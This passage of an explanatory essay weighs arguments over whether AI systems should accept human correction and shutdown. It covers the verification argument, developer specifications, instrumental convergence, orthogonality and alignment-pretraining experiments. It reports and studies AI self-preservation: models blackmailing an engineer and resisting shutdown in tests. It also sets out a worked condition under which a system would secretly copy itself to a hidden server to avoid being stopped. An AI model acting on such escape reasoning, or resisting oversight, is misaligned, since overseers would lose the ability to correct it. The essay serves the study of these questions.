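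Decisions that affect many people need a basis other than superior knowledge. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), argues that people who disagree about justice but need a common policy owe respect to a procedure that gives each of them an equal say. An economist who is sure that the voters chose the wrong tax still has to pay it, even if she is right. Better forecasts from an AI would not change this, because the vote's authority comes from giving each person an equal say and doesn't depend on how well the voters forecast.

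Few orders to AI systems come from such a procedure, though. A user's request or a company's product rule rests on contracts, property and the laws that allow them, which give it a weaker claim to obedience than a vote would. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, suggests judging whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether people gain or use the power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they act openly. A company's order to help hide its product's dangers from regulators would do badly on all three.

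These arguments would apply even if everyone knew an AI's values were sound. Nobody can know that about present systems, which gives people a more pressing reason to insist on being able to correct them.

### When nobody can check the system's values

Developers can test how a system behaves, but they cannot yet verify its values or be sure that it will keep behaving well in new situations. A system can know the facts and still value the wrong things, so more knowledge does not solve this problem unless it also improves the system's values, which is a separate claim.

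Suppose a system is deciding whether to override an instruction. Compared with obeying, overriding does 1 unit of good if the system's judgment is right and 100 units of harm if it is wrong. Suppose also that such judgments are right nine times in ten. The expected value of overriding is then

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the stakes. With a possible loss of 100 and a gain of 1, the system would have to be right about 99.01% of the time to break even. If the possible loss were only 5, overriding would have an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the argument would favour it. The calculation therefore supports accepting correction mainly where a mistake would be grave or hard to undo.

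A confident system will replace the 0.9 with its own probability, perhaps 0.999, and get 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, which makes overriding look worthwhile. Nothing in the formula prevents this, and further learning may well make the system more confident.

The best reply is that 0.9 is the share of systems that turn out to be right among those people cannot tell apart, not the system's own confidence. Suppose ten systems pass the same tests and report 99.9% confidence, but only nine have sound values. The tenth bases its figure on its faulty values, so its confidence is no evidence that it is sound.

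People have to choose a single policy for all ten systems. If they let a system override them whenever it is 99.9% sure, they get nine gains of 1 and one loss of 100, an average of −9.1. If they require every system to accept correction, they give up the total gain of 9 but avoid the loss of 100. A system with sound values that understood people's position would want them to choose the second policy, even though it would sometimes have to give way when it was right.

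This reply justifies the policy, but it may not persuade a system that is deciding whether to obey. A sound system with private proof of its own soundness would do better in that one case by overriding people, and an unsound system might wrongly think it had such proof. Developers therefore cannot rely on the system to recalculate each time whether to obey. They need to train it to have a lasting disposition to accept correction, and the argument does not show that this training will succeed.

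The case for the policy would also weaken if people got better at checking AI systems. If 995 out of every 1,000 systems that passed the tests were sound, overriding at the same stakes would be worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. Adewumi and colleagues would still keep human oversight, and they reject any time limit on it because they think some of their arguments will always hold.

### What developers ask of their systems

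Anthropic's published reasoning is close to the verification argument. The company writes that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. It therefore wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic argues that a good person in Claude's position would accept such oversight during the current period of AI development, so this priority does not put safety above goodness.

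Anthropic adds that it does not want "blind obedience", even to itself. Claude may object to an order or decline it, but it should not actively undermine people with a proper role in checking AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop. Anthropic accepts that Claude should therefore not undermine appropriate oversight even to prevent someone else's attack with a biological weapon.

The document also covers a case in which Claude, while working on a task, finds evidence that the business using it is running a massive fraud. Anthropic urges caution because Claude may not know of an innocent explanation, often cannot verify what it has found or consult a colleague, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it into acting. Claude could also repeat the same error across many conversations. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue, ideally before the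 work starts, rather than take drastic action on its own. If Claude finds itself persuaded that it should help someone gain outsized power, it should take this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it, and become more suspicious the more confident it feels.

OpenAI puts more weight on people's right to decide. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. To stay faithful, a model should work out what OpenAI, developers and users want and value, and use judgment where its understanding is incomplete. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not equate this faithfulness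 with literal obedience.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage that limits a model's judgment about what people want. A model that decides for itself what a user truly wants, or which future society should have, takes the choice away from people, "risking paternalism or worse". It may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz also describes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any signs of their own misalignment. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

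Some people think Anthropic's approach is riskier. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports the view that a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions has no such goal to justify disobedience. Any system that accepts correction because an argument persuaded it has this problem, since another argument might persuade it otherwise. But a model that only follows instructions would carry out the genocidal order in Bengio's scenario.

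### The case for machines that refuse

Bengio's scenario is extreme, but *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary machines also need to refuse orders sometimes. It would be dangerous for a robot guide dog to obey a blind man who tells it to go because the light is green if a driver is about to run the red. It would also be dangerous for a nurse robot to fetch water for a patient who asks for it while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.

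Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine to check, before acting on a command, whether it is feasible, safe, permissible and efficient. The machine must give reasons for any refusal, and often the person should be able to overrule it. They would let a user overrule a refusal meant to protect that user, but not one that protects nearby workers, who cannot consent to the risk. A user could also overrule a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds, after acknowledging the violation and accepting liability for it. They regard even autonomous machines as primarily tools that extend people's will.

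Some philosophers object to that description, at least for machines that might have minds, and their objection draws on an older argument about people. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who gladly defers to her husband in everything because she thinks it is her proper role. Hill argues that she does not appreciate her own equal moral standing, and that her contentment does not make up for this. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza similarly argue that if an AI system deserved the same moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than theirs. By contrast, Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it need not be wrong to create beings who truly want to serve.

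The objection matters only if AI systems can have moral status, and Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has any. If some systems did, giving them freedom to explore new values would conflict with the verification argument, because people could not tell whether the new values were sound. A corrigible system need not be servile, since it can argue and refuse tasks, but it must accept retraining or shutdown, which is a lot to ask of a being that matters morally. If such beings exist, a policy that protects people from systems with unsound values may also wrong systems whose values are sound.

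### Three orders

Suppose a company tells its assistant to send phishing emails to everyone in a database. The right to run one's own affairs does not cover defrauding other people, and no fair procedure produced the order. The verification argument does not support complying either, because a mistaken refusal usually leaves people free to correct the system or find another way. Slavkovik and colleagues give this as an example of conscientious objection, yet under their rules the user could overrule the refusal by accepting liability. This fits badly with their own reasoning about nearby workers, since the recipients of the emails have not consented to the risk either. The assistant need only decline, and it has no comparable justification for wiping the database or secretly sabotaging the company.

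Suppose a man tells a household robot to paint his kitchen orange, and the robot correctly predicts that he will hate it within a month. Under Raz's original test, the robot seems to have no duty to obey, because the man would be happier if it chose the colour. The verification argument gives it little reason to obey, because a mistake would waste only a few tins of paint. The best reason to obey is that the kitchen is his. The robot should tell him what it expects and then paint the kitchen orange, and OpenAI's guidance supports this.

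Self-rule is a less certain guide when a person's own instructions conflict. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells a model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model can follow the later instruction, but it first checks that the user means to override the earlier one. Mowshowitz would let people make such instructions harder to override.

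An order to shut down is different because the stakes are higher. Suppose an operator stops a system halfway through a long research project that the system rightly considers valuable. The system may know far more about the research than she does, so under Raz's test it might again have no duty to obey. But she may be stopping it because of a fault that it cannot detect in itself. An unnecessary stop wastes some hours of work, while a system that resists also takes away her means of correcting its later mistakes. It can object, and it can warn her if stopping abruptly would be dangerous, but then it should stop. It may still need to check that she is entitled to give the order, since a thief could also order a security system to shut down.

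None of the ten examples that Slavkovik and colleagues discuss is a stop order. The closest is a driverless car that refuses to let people drive at night because too many accidents have happened when they did. The car's record may justify that rule in general, but the rule would also prevent a driver from taking the wheel when she notices that the cameras have failed. Slavkovik and colleagues also suggest that a machine could learn for itself which commands to question, by examining a random sample and looking for patterns. A self-teaching system that did this with stop orders could learn to resist them without anyone having approved the change.

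## Whether learning can change what a system finally wants

A system could learn to resist stop orders while keeping the goal it started with. Suppose a laboratory builds a system whose only final goal is to prove a certain theorem, and lets it study whatever might help. In time it learns how its servers work, who can switch them off and how often anyone checks the logs. Its only final goal is still the proof, but it now has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't finish the proof otherwise, and some idea of how to do so.

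The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. He expects many intelligent agents to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would improve their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom avoids because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return without feeling an urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want.

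### When resisting a stop order pays

Suppose the system is certain to prove the theorem if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that the laboratory will stop it first. If it accepts that risk, it succeeds 80% of the time. It could instead copy itself to a hidden server. If the copy escapes notice, it will certainly finish the proof, but if the laboratory finds the copy, it will scrap the project. Hiding a copy is therefore the better plan if it has more than an 80% chance of working. If *s* is the chance that people will stop the system and *q* is the chance that the copy escapes notice, the condition is

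*q* > 1 − *s*

A system that knows little about computer security might put *q* at 10% and leave the servers alone. After a year of wide reading, it might put *q* at 95%. It might also read the laboratory's emails and find that a shutdown is more likely than it had assumed, which raises *s* and makes a riskier escape worthwhile. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as it expects something else to serve that goal better. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it will behave once it has learned more.

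However, a fixed goal does not always lead to resistance. Bostrom's argument about survival applies to an agent whose goal extends into the future. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question gains nothing by running tomorrow. A system may also have less reason to resist if someone else is ready to take over its work. If there is a 90% chance that a successor would finish the proof after a shutdown, accepting a 20% risk of shutdown gives a success rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so hiding a copy is better only if it works more than 98% of the time.

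Resistance may also take more effort than it is worth. Bostrom makes a similar point about resources, which an agent may not find worth acquiring if it lacks inexpensive technology or faces rivals as powerful as itself. Finally, the system's final goal may include stopping when told to. If the goal was to work on the theorem only for as long as the laboratory wanted, hiding a copy would defeat that goal.

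A modest goal offers only limited protection. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them and building better instruments for counting, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes another tradition in AI, in which a goal is a state of the world that a system either has or has not brought about. Such a system could stop after counting 32 paperclips, but until then an order to stop would still be an obstacle to its goal.

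### Orthogonality and goal preservation

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system intelligent enough to outwit a laboratory would not necessarily decide that proving a theorem isn't worth the trouble. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that might be unable to hold a very complex goal, or a highly intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

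The thesis is about which agents are possible and implies nothing about which ones developers are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from this modest claim to a stronger one and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom does make one claim about likelihood. In 2012, before developers began training large language models on human writing, he wrote that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

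Even if intelligence does not determine a system's final goal, learning might still change the goal it has. Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent would usually prevent this, because it judges every action by its current goal, including the action of changing that goal. An agent that wants to prove a theorem would be less likely to prove it if it stopped wanting to, so it would judge that change to be a bad idea. The argument applies only to final goals, since an agent will revise its subgoals whenever it learns something useful.

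A system with a faulty goal that reasoned this way would resist retraining, because retraining would replace the goal. But a system whose final goal was to accept people's corrections would protect that goal too, whatever it later read. If the argument is sound, wide reading makes a system better at pursuing its final goal without changing that goal.

Bostrom notes some exceptions. An agent might want to become compassionate, for example, or might drop part of its goal to save storage space. Others might reward or punish it for what it wants. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser at the mercy of a stronger AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. Adopting that goal would lead to more paperclips, because the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion if the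 maximiser adopts it, and will otherwise destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across.

People could, for a time, be in the stronger AI's position. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip AI of human-level intelligence that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would not believe it, since it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes its code easier for people to check. Because its goal has changed, it no longer wants to overpower everyone when it becomes able to.

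Miller and colleagues give three conditions that likely hold in most cases where an AI changes its own final goal. The AI expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can observe at least part of its goal. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would probably keep its original goal, because it would not need to care how others treated it. Powerful overseers who can inspect an AI's goals might therefore give it a reason to adopt better ones, but only while they can still stop it.

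### Totschnig's case for revising a goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI might change its final goal simply because it came to understand the world better. He rejects the assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its beliefs. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own goal, whereas engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can find its own way to a goal someone else has set.

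One of his arguments is that an agent has to interpret its goal in terms of what it knows, so the interpretation can change as it learns. Following Steve Petersen, he asks whether an object shaped like a paperclip still counts as one if making such objects has used up all the paper and all the people. Exact specifications do not settle such questions permanently, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, old instructions might mention phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. Anyone following them today would have to give up or guess what the writers would have wanted if they had known that phlogiston does not exist.

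An instruction to obey has the same weakness. Suppose a system's final goal is to follow its owner's instructions. After reading company law, it might conclude that its owner is the firm, not the engineer at the keyboard. After reading psychology, it might decide that the orders she gives at midnight do not count as instructions. She would then have lost control of the system, even though the wording of its goal had not changed. Totschnig accepts that critics could say the goal had not nominally changed. He also accepts that any estimate of how far its meaning would shift is speculative.

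He considers his other argument incontrovertible. It concerns whether the agent would accept its goal at all:

1. A general AI would have a general understanding of the world, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are.
3. A goal has force only if it serves some value or principle. Otherwise it is irrelevant.
4. The AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.
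5. Those values would depend on its understanding of the world, so it might replace its original goal as that understanding grew.

Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from each individual's will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is right, once it finds values in the relevant source. He concludes that fears of an AI fixated on making paperclips are unfounded, and that hopes of controlling a human-level or superhuman AI are too. But if, as he says, nobody can predict what worldview such an AI would develop, it might give up paperclips for something equally bad for people.

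The move from step 3 to step 4 is also doubtful. A historian can understand why a medieval knight kept his oath without feeling bound by it herself. Similarly, an AI might understand that nothing justifies its goal and keep pursuing it anyway, unless it already cared whether its goals were justified. Many people do care, which may be why the argument seems natural when applied to people. An AI might care too, but its intelligence alone would not guarantee that.

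### Changing a goal by accident

Dennis, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on Totschnig's paper, doubts that real agents would keep their goals as reliably as Bostrom's argument suggests. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal could still change it by mistake, because it predicts the results of its actions using a model of the world, and a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself.

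Self-teaching systems seem especially prone to such mistakes because they change themselves routinely. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of altering the system's goal in a way it did not foresee, independently of the other updates. After 100 updates, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that retrained every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, would reach 100 updates in about three weeks. The 1% is only an illustration, and finding a realistic figure would require experiments on self-training.

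Dennis also expects that some systems will change their goals deliberately. Calculating the best possible action usually takes too long, so a system may settle for one that is good enough, avoid risky ones, or follow rules that take priority over the score. Such a system may not reject an action merely because it would change the goal. She also imagines a system whose highest aim is to serve humanity and which chooses narrower goals to that end. It might make paperclips, then switch to another goal when there are enough. She thinks this system might still count as fully autonomous, even though its highest aim never changes.

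The safety of such a system would depend on who chose its highest aim. Dennis thinks an AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly if designers could state human values accurately and build them in. They would lose that guarantee if the AI worked out its own values. In existing research, values mostly serve as constraints on a system's choices. One design she cites uses the laws of war to veto an autonomous weapon's choice of targets.

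### Two meanings of intelligence

Many arguments that AI could cause human extinction combine orthogonality with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. The claim about control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about and more, while orthogonality is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

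A machine with only instrumental intelligence might resemble today's Go programs, which play better than any human but never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider this wider thinking an important part of general intelligence. People who can do it can also ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think about its off switch could not also think about whether its goal is worth pursuing.

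Häggström answers that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be wrong, because it could consider anything that people can. But if it cared only about winning at Go, the deaths would not count against its plan. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung similarly argues that orthogonality does not assume a system is ignorant of morality or unable to reconsider its goals. In most situations, the system has no reason to change them. A footballer can understand why the other team's players want to win, but if she wants her own team to win, changing her loyalties would put that at risk because she might end up playing for the other side.

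These replies answer the charge that the argument relies on two kinds of intelligence, because a single system could be generally intelligent, understand ethics and still keep a terrible goal. However, they assume that the system has a definite final goal by which to judge any change. Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals and revise them. Häggström suggests that people do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try different ones. An AI that learned from people might be similarly unsure, and then his argument would not show that its goals would stay the same. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage.

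Häggström also offers a picture, based on a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, that allows for both views. It treats a system's final goal as a point that moves when the system revises the goal. If orthogonality holds, the point can come to rest almost anywhere, so the goal may stay where the designers put it. If every sufficiently intelligent agent must arrive at the same morality, the point can come to rest in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, each attracting the goals that start near it, or the point might never settle.

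If a system's goals can settle into several stable sets as it learns, designers cannot make it keep any goal they like, but they can try to start it with goals that will develop into the set they want. People who want a system to go on learning and still accept correction need at least one stable set of goals that allows both, and there may not be one. A system that accepts correction today might also be moving toward goals that would lead it to stop.

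### If learning leads to moral truth

Learning might also improve a system's goals. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. If their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, an AI that learned enough might gain moral insight too. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes a similar, usually unspoken assumption that a more capable AI will also be more moral.

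To guarantee this, Häggström says, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each claim had a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, but he concedes that most of his defence of stable goals would fail if it were true.

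Dung rejects the objection that moral truths would motivate any superintelligence to be good. One reason for doubt, from Bostrom, is that even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, its other desires may be strong enough to override them. For example, a smoker can sincerely believe that she should not smoke near her baby and feel some pressure to stop, but still light another cigarette.

Even a system that became morally better might not become more obedient. It would refuse to send phishing emails, even if its user insisted. It would accept a shutdown if it concluded that this was right, perhaps because people could not yet verify its values. But it might override the order if it concluded that carrying on would do more good.

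The moral truth might also be unwelcome. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if morality required maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would want to turn matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be a poor use of the material. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested reserving a small part of the accessible universe, such as the Milky Way, for people and using the rest to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate that position.

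*Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* considers another possibility, that a system might adopt several conflicting goals and become unable to act. It would then not carry out any orders, including good ones.

### Values learned from people

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) rejects the view that intelligence and values are separate in language models. Heylighen argues that living things must constantly maintain and repair themselves to survive, and that natural selection has given them many overlapping preferences that help them do so, such as a dislike of bitter fruit, which may be poisonous. Language models have no such needs. Their goals come from users' requests, and if their power supply failed, they would do nothing to restore it. He concludes that they have no motive of their own to preserve themselves or dominate people.

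Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. No physical computer could evaluate them all, so he thinks it is impossible to compute any realistic utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. He thinks this also rules out instrumental convergence.

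Heylighen gives a good reason to doubt that language models have anything like an animal's appetite for power, but instrumental convergence does not depend on one. Bostrom argued that an agent with no concern for its own survival could still value survival as a means to another goal, and a goal from a user's request would be enough. If a user asks an agent to keep a website online, the agent has a reason to prevent a power failure, even though the goal came from the user.

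Instrumental reasoning also doesn't require a complete utility function. A chess program cannot work through every possible game, but it still protects its queen because losing it usually makes winning harder. An agent with a rough idea of its task and surroundings could recognise a shutdown as an obstacle in the same way. The absorbed values Heylighen describes may still affect which goals a language model is likely to have. But human writing contains many conflicting values, so researchers have to measure which preferences a model has acquired.

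### How far the arguments apply to language models

Many of these arguments, like the off-switch models, describe an agent that maximises a utility function. Developers do not normally write such a function into a language model. They use rewards in training, but the finished model may not represent the reward. It may instead have several loosely connected tendencies that depend on how a user words a request. Bostrom's argument that an agent would protect its final goal is weaker if the agent has no single goal to protect.

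A system can protect a goal only if it also has some influence over its own training. Composer had none when Cursor's engineers changed its reward. The model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues had some, because it chose its own edits. If future systems choose their own exercises or edits, any preferences they have about their own goals could start to affect how training changes them.

Instrumental convergence applies more directly. A language-model agent can treat a stop order as an obstacle even without a permanent goal, as long as its task takes several steps and it can reason about what might interrupt it. If its goal ends with the task, it has little to gain from surviving longer, but longer tasks and lasting memories would give it more to gain. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, possibly because of such reasoning, trained habit, or both.

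Orthogonality still holds as a claim about what is possible, but training on human writing probably makes some goals much more likely than others. Further training can then change the system's goals. Dung tentatively argues that orthogonality would hold for a superintelligence created with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning. One reason to agree is that developers can reward almost any outcome they can measure, whether or not it is good for people.

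Totschnig had future general AI in mind, but his argument about the meaning of goals already fits language models fairly well. Developers give them instructions in ordinary words, such as "act in the user's interest", and the models have to interpret those words. A model might read a document that changes how it interprets such an instruction, even though its weights stay fixed. Normally the effect would last only while the document remained in the conversation. But if the model saved its new interpretation to memory, it could read that interpretation the next day and treat it as settled.

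## What systems take in from human writing

A language model gets most of its training text during pretraining, when it learns to predict how passages continue. Storing facts helps it do this, since it can't complete "The capital of Peru is" without some record of Lima. Representing people's attitudes also helps. A forum post that begins with a tenant's complaint about her landlord will probably go on to blame him, and a model will predict the rest better if it represents what she wants and how angry she is.

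*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job. A Claude model that had been through only pretraining continued the story by having the colleague secretly want the job himself and write her a lukewarm reference. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas". After pretraining, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to the paper, this training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many the model can already produce.

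The Assistant is an AI, so a model may fill in its character from what people have written about AIs. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its "secret goal", and had the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training rewarded such a goal. The model supplied a likely ending to a leading sentence, and this doesn't show that it would ever try to make paperclips.

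Written descriptions can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so.

### Russell's argument from imitation

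At the Hindustan Times leadership summit in November 2026, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, argued that AI systems that imitate people pick up their aims as well as their language (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*). Until about 2020, he said, researchers tried to build systems that chose actions likely to serve their own interests. Then they "started just imitating human beings". Because the people whose writing these systems learn from want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, he thinks the likely result is "entities that have all of those same objectives".

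As evidence, Russell described tests in which systems believed that an engineer might switch them off. The systems went through his email, found that he had done something wrong and blackmailed him. Russell said that such an instinct could one day lead AI systems to take over the internet. Shutting down the internet to regain control would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

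Heylighen's point that a language model has no body to keep alive does not answer this argument, because a model could reproduce the behaviour of someone who fears death without having anything to fear.

Predicting what a character will do is different from sharing its aims. A crime novelist can work out where a poisoner would hide the bottle without wanting anyone dead. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model and the Assistant, the character it simulates. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as with any character in a story, but they are more cautious about attributing goals to the model itself. The model might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or it might have aims that the character hides. They don't know how fully the Assistant's traits explain what a model does.

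This distinction offers less protection once a model has acting access. The novelist's poisoner harms no one, but when an agent writes a command, software runs it. If a model predicts that an AI facing shutdown would copy itself to another server, and writes the command to do so, the copy will exist whether or not the model wanted anything. Safety then depends on which character the model produces, and how reliably.

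Russell's argument does not settle that. People have written about blackmailers, but also about officials who leave when their term ends and employees who accept a decision they think is wrong. A model that imitates people could draw on any of these examples. The systems in the blackmail tests may instead have treated shutdown as an obstacle to their task, as Bostrom's argument would predict. To find out how much a model's reading affects its behavior, researchers have to change what it reads and keep everything else the same.

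### Training models on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model that were meant to differ only in what they read about AI. They pretrained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a second stage, called midtraining, they trained it on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

The researchers trained one version of the model on the ordinary text. For another, they used lists of terms to filter out general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter removed favourable accounts of AI as well as unfavourable ones. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text.

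Two further versions were trained on the ordinary text plus documents that other language models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. These were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, each about an AI facing a difficult choice. In the documents for one version, the AI chose the misaligned action, while in those for the other, it considered that action but chose the aligned one.

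The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to evaluators to follow the specification. The added documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the questions drawn from a textbook.

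| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Filtering reduced misaligned answers on both sets of questions, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have had some effect. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions even though the documents had not covered their scenarios. Adding accounts of misaligned AIs made little difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

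The two-option format makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could come from models that have learned little about how an AI assistant should behave. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, which cancels out a tendency to pick the first answer but also moves a model with that tendency closer to 50%.

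Guessing cannot explain all the results, though. The model gave misaligned answers to 67% of the article questions when the researchers added the misaligned documents only during midtraining, and to 74% when they added them in a short extra stage at the end. These models were trained on about a tenth as many added tokens as the version in the table, so the timing seems to have mattered more than the amount.

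### How much survives further training

Tice and colleagues trained every version as an assistant in the same way, using 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Both datasets included safety examples. The last column of the table gives the results without any instruction to be harmless. The model trained on text about aligned AIs still did best, although its score was slightly worse than before.

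The model that read about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up giving fewer misaligned answers than the one that read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But models that read the same kind of documents late in training still gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the questions, compared with 35% for the model that read only ordinary text. Bad examples can therefore have a lasting effect, but it is hard to predict when they will.

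The kind of writing also mattered. The researchers also tested adding public-domain fiction altered to include admirable AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because much of a novel is scenery and plot, or because the documents resembled the test questions much more closely. If the resemblance explains the difference, the main result would be less impressive, because a model might learn how AIs answer a certain kind of question without becoming safer elsewhere.

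Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simplistic. Their models were too weak to work as agents with tools, so the experiment measured the models' answers about what an AI would do. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of this on a stronger model, a pretrained one about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, trained another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and left a third alone. All three then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training that might hide the differences.

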